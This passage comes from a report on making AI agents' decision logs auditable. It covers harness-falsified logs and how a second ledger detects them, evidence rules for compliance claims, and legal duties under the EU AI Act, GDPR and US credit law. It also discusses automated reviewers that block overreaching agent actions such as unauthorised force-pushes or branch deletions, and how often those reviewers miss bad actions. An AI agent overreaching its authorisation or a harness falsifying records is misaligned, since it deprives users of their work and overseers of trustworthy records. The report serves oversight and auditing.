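These checks cannot detect an event that never reaches the log. If the software had failed to write an entry for the force-push, the log would have looked exactly like the second table from the start, and an honest witness would have stored "2 entries, c46e". *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as an explicit non-goal, even though it backs up its chain with a blockchain.

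Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how well a hash chain protects a log when the software writing the log falsifies it. That software is the harness, which passes messages to and from the model and carries out its tool calls. They added a hash chain to the log kept by the harness of aider, a programming agent, then made the harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, so it revealed neither kind of change.

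A record can be missing tool calls even if nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that the records of 19 out of 28 ordinary runs with GPT-5.5 were missing tool calls for this reason or a similar one, although each record looked complete.

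### A second account to compare with

The test environment exposed the missing calls because it kept its own log outside the harness. One part of the log covered everything that passed between the harness and the model, and the other covered each process that started and each file that changed. A program then compared this log with the harness's record, treating anything found only in the log as an omission and anything found only in the record as a fabrication or an alteration.

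In the cleanest test, Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules for this comparison before running three harnesses a total of 84 times. They then removed, changed or added one item in copies of 66 records. The program caught 64 of the 66 alterations. It found no fabrications in the 84 unaltered records but reported missing items in 15, all of them tool calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped.

In an earlier test with five record formats, the program caught 109 of 115 alterations. Harnesses add some text of their own, such as error messages, so the program needs a list of exemptions, and its false alarms are harder to assess because they depended on that list. It wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when the exemptions were chosen in advance, but only one when Dai and colleagues wrote them after looking at the records. A company adopting the method should expect to do some of this tuning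 for every new log format.

Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. The best of three models detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, deciding by majority vote of three, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

The ledger of model traffic records what the model received and sent, whether or not it was true. In another experiment, the harness replaced a failing test result with a passing one before the model saw it, so the ledger recorded the false result. The part of the ledger that recorded activity on the computer included the test process's exit code, which revealed the substitution in all 11 cases where a test had failed. An operator who controls the ledger could also rewrite it. In the 84 runs, the model provider had kept its own copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. An auditor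 with access to such copies wouldn't have to trust the operator's record of the model calls.

A ledger of model traffic would show if a company's justification log had dropped or reworded an automated reviewer's verdict and rationale, because these are a model's reply. The ledger wouldn't reveal similar changes to a human approver's reasons, which aren't part of that traffic.

A log of what the AI's commands did is a second account that takes less work to keep. The server that holds a company's code branches can record every deletion, and an auditor can look for deletions without a matching approval in the decision log. The auditor can't find missing refusals this way, because a blocked command has no effect on the server.

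Numbering events where they happen can also reveal lost entries. In *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of several agents, separate recorders number every model call, tool call and message that they observe, so an entry lost later leaves a gap in the numbers. This does not reveal actions that bypass the recorders, because those are never numbered.

### Three conditions for supporting a claim

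Companies rarely make claims about a single log entry. They say that a person approves every external email, or that every action has a record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a continuation of the work by Nian and colleagues, asks what evidence could settle a claim like that. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the claim has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. For a claim that every action met a policy, the possible verdicts are:

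- Contradicted, if the records establish that at least one action violated the policy.
- Supported, if there is evidence that the records captured every action and each one complied.
- Undecidable in all other cases.

In this example, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. A grant is a permission that a person approves beforehand, naming the recipient and the attachment's hash. Policy P-7 requires a grant for every external email with an attachment. The claim is that every such email the agent sent in March 2026 met version 3 of P-7. The three records are the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

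Zhao's proofs assume that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its own log but never invents any. They also assume that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't change those records. All three proofs then show that two histories can leave the same records even though the claim is true in one and false in the other, which is the same reason nobody could apply rule 4 without the user's request.

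The first condition is that a record the agent doesn't write must cover the agent's actions. Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log. If the agent sent an email without a grant and left it out of the log, the claim would be false, but the auditor would see the same records as if it were true. The claim therefore can't be supported unless some other record would have shown the email.

The authorisation also has to cover the action's arguments, the details that determine its effect. Suppose a person approved every recipient and attachment in one month, but only the agent's log records this. In an otherwise identical month, nobody approved one of the emails, but the agent's log falsely records an approval. The independent records are the same for both months, so they can't reveal the false entry. The same problem arises if an independent log records that a person approved "send email" but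 omits the recipient, because the person may have approved a different one. In the branch example, an approval to "delete a branch" wouldn't establish that the user had agreed to lose `feature/login`.

The last condition is to check completeness separately from integrity. In the month with the unlogged email, leaving the email out changed none of the entries the agent submitted, so every signature, hash and outside checkpoint of those entries is still valid. These checks therefore can't rule out an unlogged email, however many witnesses there are.

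Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence. One email that the agent demonstrably sent is enough, provided that the log of grants is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant for that email.

Zhao then takes the March claim through five states of the evidence:

| State | What the auditor finds | The email | The March claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | None to judge | Undecidable |
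| B | All three logs agree on one email's recipient and attachment, and a person approved the grant first | Complies | Needs the same match for every other email |
| C | The agent's chat window logged a confirmation and the gateway a delivery, but the complete log of grants has no grant | Violates P-7 | Contradicted |
| D | The agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable | Cannot be supported |
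| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four | The fourth is undecidable | Cannot be supported |

In state C, someone may well have clicked "confirm", but the agent's own interface recorded the click, and P-7 requires a grant from the server. In state D, the auditor should not report a violation, because the grant may have existed and been lost with the server's log. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failing. In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that it doesn't log, the entry may have gone missing from its log, or a person may have used the same email account.

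No state in the example reaches "supported". That would require a complete gateway log for March, a matching grant for every delivery, and a way to tell the agent's emails from those that people sent from the same account.

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is generous, given how easily Dai and colleagues made a harness do so. Without that assumption, the three conditions would still apply, since dropping it only adds ways for a log to be wrong. But the contradiction in state C would be weaker, because the gateway shows only that an email left a shared account, and only the agent's own log shows that the agent sent it. Zhao also acknowledges that nobody has tested the method and that no agent ran in the example. Even perfect records wouldn't show what the person who approved a grant had understood.

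### How far current software gets

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on a four-level scale:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them |
| 2 | Hash-chained: changing one entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed: outsiders can verify entries without relying on the original system |

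The scale is a reasonable shorthand for integrity, but it has no level for an outside checkpoint and doesn't measure completeness. An operator that holds the signing key could remove the force-push from the log, rebuild the chain, sign it again and still be at Level 3.

Dai and colleagues had a language model examine the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, and the other thirteen had no such log. A second model, from another company, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen.

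*Agent Audit* (Nian and colleagues, 2026) offers less direct evidence. It describes a scanner that checks agents' code and settings for security flaws before the agents are run. The scanner reported 617 findings in six well-known open-source projects and classed 269 as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. The argument is that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

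That may be so, but the scanner didn't examine the projects' logs, and a program with a security hole can still have a good log. The count may also be inflated, since only 134 of the 617 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the scanner on another project, OpenClaw, automatic sorting classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because the scanner flagged privileges that OpenClaw grants its extensions on purpose.

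Their figures on delay are more useful. Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, checks each call's arguments against a set of policies, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

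These times are for policy checks run by a program. If a reviewer has to decide whether "clean up old branches" authorises a deletion, and then write down why, the time will depend on the model it uses. But the test does show that signatures and hashes add too little time to justify leaving them out.

The third set of experiments deals with logs that are already missing. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a method that slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor who has the keys can work out from the text alone which agent wrote which part. Nian and colleagues tested the method with four to six agents connected in a chain, a star or a tree, and report that it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent.

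Attribution accuracy fell sharply, to between 21% and 25%, when the experimenters removed everything that identified the agents. Other methods scored 0% to 4%. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right about 17% to 25% of the time, but the other methods' scores suggest that the measure requires more than picking the right agent.

An auditor might use this to show that a rationale came from the reviewer rather than the acting agent. It can't restore a missing ground or reveal whether someone has altered the text, and it only works if the company sets up the keys before the agents write anything. The scanner, Aegis and the recovery method all come from the same group of researchers, who say independent replication would strengthen their case.

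### Which system the verdict was about

An intact and complete record can still misidentify the system that made the judgment. Entry 0412 lists its reviewer as "model version 5, instructions version 12". If somebody edits the instructions without changing the version number, two different reviewers will have the same name in the log. An auditor who reruns the case may then get a different verdict and blame chance. The auditor also can't tell from the version number whether the reviewer's measured error rate applies, because that rate holds only for the configuration the company tested.

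A hash of the instructions avoids the ambiguity of a version number, because any change to the text produces a different hash. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) calls the hash a content-addressed identity and the version number a nominal one. A hash that identifies an agent would have to cover everything that shapes its behaviour, including the model, the instructions, the tool definitions and the settings.

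Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software or to run models and agents, and found none that records such an identity by default. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 record a version number or name by default. This helps somewhat, but the things a fixed version points to can still change. For example, Google's Vertex AI keeps unchangeable revisions of an agent, but the revisions contain the addresses of files rather than their contents. On Vercel, a team can change which model answers without releasing a new version.

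The survey is a preprint by a single author, who graded the platforms with language models. It covers only the pages consulted, and a platform may record more than its documentation describes. The central finding still looks fairly solid. A second round of grading, done without sight of the first, also found no platform that records a content-based identity by default. Each negative result lists the pages behind it, so one counterexample would correct it. Azarang expects the finding to go out of date and plans to repeat the survey by February 2027.

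A company can hash its own instructions, tool definitions and settings and put the hashes in every justification record. It also has to keep the original texts, because they can't be recovered from the hashes. A company that rents its model can't hash it, so the record can only give the date and the name the provider uses for the model.

### Deleting personal data without breaking the record

Everything so far is a reason to keep more records for longer, and in more than one place. Privacy law is a reason to keep less, because users' messages and tool results often contain personal data that the company should delete once it no longer needs it, or sooner if the person concerned has the right to request deletion. If the log is a hash chain, however, deleting an entry to comply with the law looks the same as tampering.

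*aiAuthZ* allows sensitive content to be deleted while keeping the chain verifiable. It encrypts the content and stores it outside the chain, which contains the decision and a hash of the content. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry recording the redaction. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes the same approach for blockchains, with hashes published on the blockchain and sensitive records kept elsewhere.

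The hash that remains after deletion can still reveal the content if it was short or predictable, though nobody can recover a long, unpredictable text from its hash. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can hash them all and see which one matches. Anyone who suspects whose email address was hashed can check their guess the same way. The usual remedy is to mix a long random value into each hash and destroy that value along with the content. A company should add the random values before it publishes any hashes, because it can't withdraw them from a public blockchain.

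Automatic redaction can miss personal details. Kuan's package stores hashes of a tool call's arguments along with a redacted summary. It looks for details to remove by their common formats, such as those of passwords, so it could miss a customer's medical history written in ordinary sentences.

Erasing the user's message also makes rule 4 undecidable, just as leaving it out of the log would. This is a greater loss than *aiAuthZ* suggests, although the paper is right that the fact and outcome of each decision remain provable.

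A company can partly address this by having an independent auditor check a sample of verdicts shortly before the content expires, and adding the findings to the chain as later entries. The findings would contain little personal data, so they could be kept. But they would not help someone who disputes a decision outside the sample, so the company should keep the content behind a disputed or serious decision until the dispute is over, as far as the law allows.

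A second record can roughly double the personal data at risk. The outside ledger in *Hearsay*, for example, had to hold slightly more data than the records it checked. Zhao recommends that a second record keep only the fields the decision rule needs. For branch deletions, those could be the time, the account and the branch name, which are enough to show that a deletion has no matching verdict without keeping anything the user typed.

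## What the law requires to be recorded and disclosed

Some laws require a company to log events, some to give reasons to the person affected, and some to let a regulator or court test those reasons. A company that meets one of these duties may not have met the others. Privacy law also limits what the company may keep about a decision.

### One refused loan

In this invented example, an American bank uses an AI system to decide on car loans. Version 7 of its lending policy says to refuse applicants whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of their gross monthly income, unless somebody guarantees the loan. One applicant earns $1,500 every two weeks and pays $1,260 a month towards her debts. The system doubles the figure on her payslip to get a monthly income of $3,000, calculates a ratio of 42% and refuses her. But she has 26 paydays a year, which makes her monthly income $3,250 and her ratio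 38.8%, so the policy gave the bank no reason to refuse her.

| Document | Contents |
|---|---|
| Stored log | Application 8841, 3 March, 10:15. System version 2.3. Income $3,000 a month, debt payments $1,260 a month, ratio 42%. Refused. |
| Notice to the applicant | "Excessive obligations in relation to income" |
| What a reviewer would still need | The payslip. How the system turned it into a monthly figure. The policy in force on 3 March. Whether anyone checked for a guarantor. Whether a person or the system made the final decision. What happened to applicants with similar figures. |

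The log accurately describes what the system did, and the notice gives the true reason for the refusal. But the notice doesn't mention the $3,000, which the applicant would probably have recognized as wrong. A regulator who reads the log sees the $3,000 but can't tell it is wrong without the payslip.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main logging duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those for sensitive uses such as credit scoring and hiring (Annex III) and safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I). *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, or monitoring it in use. None of these purposes requires a log to show why anyone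 judged a decision justified.

The Act also doesn't specify what data to record. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, that depends on the system's intended purpose and the results of its risk assessment. The bank's one-line log might well be enough.

Article 12 is more specific about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. These logs come closer to a justification record because they include some of the grounds for the decision and who checked it. They need not include the standard those people applied or why they accepted the match.

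*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible or to oversight that nobody properly exercised. That is a good reason to record responsibility and oversight too, but Article 12 doesn't list such records, so a company could reasonably dispute the paper's legal conclusion.

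The neighbouring articles don't fill the gap. They divide duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it (here, the bank). The table relies on Zhao for Article 14 and on Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* for the rules on logs.

| Article | What it requires | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider tells the deployer how to collect and interpret the logs | An account of any particular decision |
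| 14 | Overseers can understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily | A note of why an overseer accepted or rejected an output |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Any addition to what the logs contain |
| 26 | The deployer monitors the system, keeps the logs it controls for at least six months, and tells people when an Annex III system helps to decide about them | A reason for the decision |

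Six months is a short time to keep logs if somebody disputes a decision, although other laws may require a company to keep them for longer. The provider must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years, so a description of how the system works could outlast the evidence of what it did in one applicant's case by more than nine years.

Companies don't have to meet these duties yet. Under *Article 113* of the EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026, they apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. They apply to Annex I products from 2 August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the month and year). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for some systems already on the market.

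The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for them. Two draft standards deal with logging. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, also covers human oversight, and the international one is ISO/IEC 24970. According to Help Net Security, neither had been finished by April 2026, and in October Zhao still described standards bodies as drafting guidance on logging. If the EU formally adopts a finished European standard, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

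The standards may not help much with justification even when finished. Zhao observes that current drafts specify what a system should record or enable, but not which records would settle a particular claim about it.

The Act gives some reviewers powers to investigate. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order the companies it supervises under the Act to give it access to their AI systems, explain those systems, and retain relevant data and documents. It can fine them for misleading answers. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation kept under the Act when they need it for their work.

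These powers are useful only if the evidence still exists, because an order to retain data can't recover a payslip that the bank has already deleted.

### The applicant's right to an explanation in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally protects people from decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it needs to for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people facing these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

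The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet that she could not afford it.

A firm that only supplies a score can still fall under these rules. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that an earlier ruling applied Article 22 to the score itself when another company "draws strongly" on it.

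Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". But the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, so this account couldn't explain the refusal. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK needed at least:

- the personal data that the firm had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
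- the ranges within which different data received the same value

To let CK check that this information was accurate, the expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score it had disclosed differed from the one that led to the refusal.

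This kind of explanation would be much more useful to the loan applicant than the American notice. A European bank could tell her, "You would have passed with a monthly income of $3,150 or more." She earns $3,250, so she would know that something was wrong. She could then ask for the data the bank held about her and find the $3,000 figure.

But she may understand an explanation without being able to verify it. If the bank had really refused her because of her postcode, and the sentence about income was false, she couldn't tell from her payslip. To check whether the bank's explanation was true, a reviewer would need something like the expert's list, including results for other people.

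Companies often refuse to disclose such details because they are trade secrets or contain other people's data. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires a company that objects on these grounds to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. An Austrian rule that normally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with EU law.

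The AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output, if the effects are serious enough. The right applies to most of the uses listed in Annex III and no others, and according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, it does not apply where other EU law already provides it.

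*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 doesn't require the deployer to hand over the evidence. A bank might say that the system calculated an applicant's debt ratio and that the ratio was too high, and claim to have explained both the system's role and the decision.

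It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in Chapter IX, which the amendment didn't postpone, so the right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and most of the rules that classify systems as high-risk under Annex III don't apply until December 2027, so a deployer could argue that it doesn't have to explain anything until then.

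### Specific reasons for an American credit refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to tell consumers why they were refused credit. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant, and must either give the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must be specific. It isn't enough to say that an applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or didn't score high enough. The official interpretation of Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that the lender can't leave out a principal reason. A bank that refused someone because of the age of their car would have to say so, even if the connection to repaying a loan seemed unclear.

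However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice in the example therefore probably satisfies the rule, since it gives the bank's real reason in wording from a sample form in Regulation B. The rule requires something close to faithfulness, but a faithful reason can still rest on a miscalculated income.

Regulation B also requires lenders to keep consumer applications, the information used to evaluate them and the statement of reasons for 25 months after the notice, more than four times the AI Act's minimum for logs. The payslip should still be available to a regulator, although the record may not show that the system doubled the figure on it.

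The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 applying these requirements to complex algorithms. It withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the current status of either circular before citing it. Whatever their status, lenders must still give specific reasons because the Act and the regulation require them.

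### Reasons that an agency cannot replace

American courts apply a stricter rule to the reasons government agencies give. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they had bought while the company was reorganising. The Commission based its order on earlier court decisions about people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't support the order, and it refused to consider policy grounds for upholding it that the Commission hadn't relied on at the time.

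The Commission then reconsidered the case, reached the same result based on its own reasoning, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947. The Chenery rule, which the Court later applied in *Regents*, therefore doesn't guarantee a different outcome.

Suppose a government agency had refused the car loan because of the applicant's debt ratio. If she showed that the ratio was wrong, the agency's lawyers couldn't save the decision by pointing out that she had only been in her job for three months. A log that contained only "refused" would leave the agency with little to defend, even if an official had good reasons. The rule limits the reasons that a court will accept from an agency. It doesn't apply to a private bank, and it doesn't tell an agency what to log or how to explain itself to applicants.

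### Robodebt and an unlawful standard

The Chenery rule holds an agency to its stated reasons, but an agency can state its reasons openly, follow its own procedure and still act unlawfully. The Australian government did this with Robodebt, an automated scheme to find overpaid welfare benefits. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes a class action with about 648,000 group members over the government's use of the scheme between 2015 and 2019.

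Deanna Amato brought an earlier test case. In 2012, she was working at a café and receiving Austudy, a benefit for students. The amount she could receive depended on what she earned in each fortnight. The tax office, however, knew only that the café had paid her $24,811 over the whole year. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) describes how the government turned this into a fortnightly income:

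> $24,811 ÷ 366 days × 14 days = $949.05

A compliance officer used this figure instead of the income Amato had reported for each fortnight and concluded that the government had overpaid her by $2,924.28. The government added a penalty and took her $1,709.87 tax refund to put towards the debt. It had sent its letters to an address she had left in 2014, so she found out only when her accountant told her.

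In November 2019, the Federal Court made orders in her favour. Both sides agreed to the orders after the government conceded that the averaging was unlawful, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* quotes the Court's finding that there was "no probative material before the decision-maker" to support the assumption that she had earned the same amount every fortnight. The conclusion that she owed a debt was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", according to ACS's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*.

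A lack of records didn't cause the fault. The compliance officer noted the use of tax data and two attempts to phone Amato, and marked her circumstances and the integrity of the information as "checked". The government also had a schedule of her reported income and the averaged figure for each fortnight. It normally prepared such schedules to explain debts to people.

A justification record may or may not have exposed the fault, depending on which standard the officer entered. The officer was following an internal procedure, but the law set a different test. Amato's submissions, published by Victoria Legal Aid, quote the statute as saying a debt exists "if, and only if" the person was not entitled to the benefit.

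| | Judged by the internal procedure | Judged by the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | If the person doesn't respond and the records don't explain the difference, spread the income evenly over the period of employment | A debt exists only if the person was not entitled to the benefit |
| Ground needed | Total income and dates of employment | Income in each fortnight |
| Evidence available | The tax office's data | Amato's own reports, which supported what she had been paid |
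| Verdict | Debt of $2,924.28 | No debt established |

In the left-hand column, the record would have repeated the unlawful standard and made it look well documented. A program that checked whether the verdict followed from the grounds would have found nothing wrong. The procedure also stopped officers from using income people had previously reported unless the officers could verify it in a conversation, so it excluded the main evidence in Amato's favour.

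After Amato complained in February 2019, a second review repeated the mistake of averaging. The reviewer found that the first officer had started the calculation two weeks too early, corrected the date and reduced the debt to $2,504.42. The original debt was larger than the $2,882.20 she had received for the period, so comparing the two amounts would have shown that something was wrong. The second opinion and fuller file didn't help because both officers followed the same procedure.

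In July 2019, a month after Amato went to court, the government used its legal powers to ask the café and her bank for the missing information. The café replied within a week. The government then recalculated and found that it had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $482.83 and $3.81 in two others. It waived the $1.48 and returned her money.

A record that named the statute as its standard would have made the gap much easier to see. It would also have helped to write out the warrant linking the facts to the debt: "a person who earned $24,811 in a year earned $949.05 in every fortnight". Readers could then have asked for evidence of it. The same step appeared in many cases, so a finding against it in one would have cast doubt on the others. Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* reports that in 2021 the Federal Court declared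 that debt decisions relying solely on income averaging were invalid, subject to certain conditions.

An official can cite a statute without checking whether a department's procedure follows it. The record should therefore cite both the procedure and the legal provision behind it, and someone independent of the department should decide whether the two agree before officers apply the procedure to thousands of people.

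## What overseers can ask of the records, and how well people review them

The officer who reviewed Amato's debt had one file to check, but a company's auditor may have 100,000 records from a single month. Comparing them can expose mistakes that no single file would show. How much the auditor learns depends on which records people read and how well they spot bad decisions.

### Questions and the queries they need

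| Question | Query |
|---|---|
| Was this action within what the user authorised? | Open the entry and the messages it cites. Compare the action's targets with what the user named, and look for a later message that withdrew permission. |
| Did like cases get like verdicts? | Group entries with the same kind of action, the same policy version and similar requests. List every group that contains both verdicts. |
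| Did verdicts shift after a change of model or policy? | Run the same stored cases through the old and new versions. List the cases whose verdict changed. |
| Which exception do reviewers invoke most? | For each exception, count the approvals that cite it, then divide by the number of times its rule matched. |
| Which verdicts did somebody overturn, and at which step had they failed? | Link each verdict to later decisions about it. For each reversal, find the first step with a wrong answer. |

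A program can run part of the authorisation query across the whole log, for example by listing every approved deletion where the user's messages don't contain the name of the deleted branch. Someone still has to read the listed cases, since the user may have referred to the branches without naming them, as in "the three from last week". If a person gave the approval, the record should also include what that person saw and what they accepted, edited or escalated, as TechTarget recommends. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether they knew which branches would be deleted.

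To compare like cases, the auditor has to group them by their facts, not by the reviewer's answers. Suppose 60 users in one month ask for a pull request to be cleaned up, and each time the agent tries to force-push. The reviewer blocks 52 of the pushes and approves eight, noting in those eight that the user had authorised the push. If the auditor groups the cases by the reviewer's answers, the log looks consistent, because the reviewer approved every push marked "authorised" and blocked those marked "not authorised". The inconsistency appears only when the auditor groups the cases by the command and the wording of the request.

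Rerunning the same cases is a better way to measure the effect of a change than comparing the share of blocked actions before and after it. That comparison is easy but unreliable, because the agent's work may have changed too. Suppose the new version approves 12 cases that the old one blocked, and blocks three that the old one approved. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in 28. The auditor should also run the old version twice, to see how many verdicts change by chance.

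An overall catch rate doesn't show whether a changed reviewer now misses attacks it used to catch, so the changes in each direction matter as well as the total. After Anthropic strengthened its reviewer, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

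An exception that applies nearly every time its rule matches effectively repeals the rule, and standing permissions can do the same. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some typed commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

Counts of overturned verdicts need the most caution, because they mostly cover mistakes that led someone to complain. The query that counts them should leave out later permissions such as entry 0415, which didn't overturn anything.

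### What no query settles

None of these queries can establish whether the standard itself is right, because they only compare entries with that standard or with each other. The entries can all agree with a standard that is unlawful. In Robodebt, the officers applied the same procedure consistently, so the files would have given an auditor little to worry about.

The log can still give reason to suspect a problem with the policy. It may show that an exception applies to most cases, that appeals keep succeeding for the same reason, or that people suffer harm from actions that complied with the policy. But somebody then has to argue that the policy should change, based on the law, the consequences and what the affected people say.

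Queries also can't find a fact that nobody recorded. In one of TechTarget's examples, a customer's account looks active in one system but has a compliance hold in another. A verdict based only on the first system would follow from its recorded grounds but miss the hold.

Shi and DiFranzo add that a log can serve as evidence in holding someone accountable but isn't enough on its own. Accountability also needs a forum that can question the people responsible, judge them and require a correction, so an auditor who can run every query but can't reopen a verdict provides little oversight.

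### What an auditor misses by reading only denials

Denials are the obvious place to start because there are few of them, but they don't include the most serious errors.

Suppose an automated reviewer judges 100,000 actions, of which one in 1,000 overreaches. Suppose also that it has the error rates Anthropic measured in March, approving 17% of bad actions and blocking 0.4% of good ones. Then:

| | Approved | Blocked | Total |
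|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching | 17 | 83 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 99,500 | 400 | 99,900 |
| Total | 99,517 | 483 | 100,000 |

Only 83 of the 483 denials are correct. An auditor who reads all 483 finds 400 mistakes, most of which only made the agent retry or briefly delayed the user. The 17 wrong approvals, any of which could have destroyed someone's work, are among the other 99,517 records, about one in every 5,900. Worse, the auditor may conclude from the denials that the reviewer is too strict and have it loosened, which would let more dangerous actions through.

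The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it:

| Share of actions that overreach | Denials that are correct | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 of 1,226 (68%) | 170, or 1 in 580 approvals |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 of 483 (17%) | 17, or 1 in 5,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 of 408 (2%) | About 2, or 1 in 59,000 |

Overseers can read the denials to estimate roughly how many approvals were wrong. If the reviewer blocks 83% of bad actions, then 83 correct denials imply about 17 wrong approvals, but the estimate doesn't identify which approvals those are.

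That estimate depends on the 17% figure, which comes from only 52 cases. With the rough interval given earlier, 9% to 30%, there would be between 8 and 36 wrong approvals for the same 83 correct denials. That range may be too narrow, because the cases weren't a random sample. The published rates also may not be simple counts, because the quick filter's 6.6% miss rate doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52.

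### Sampling the approvals

To find wrong approvals, somebody has to read approvals. Suppose an auditor reads n of them, chosen at random, and finds no faults. If a share p of all approvals were faulty, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is given by:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so for small p, p ≈ 3/n

If an auditor checks n random records and finds no faults, the fault rate is therefore at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean records, the auditor can say that at most about 1% of approvals are faulty. In the example, that would still allow nearly 1,000 wrong approvals. After 3,000 clean records, the limit is about 100.

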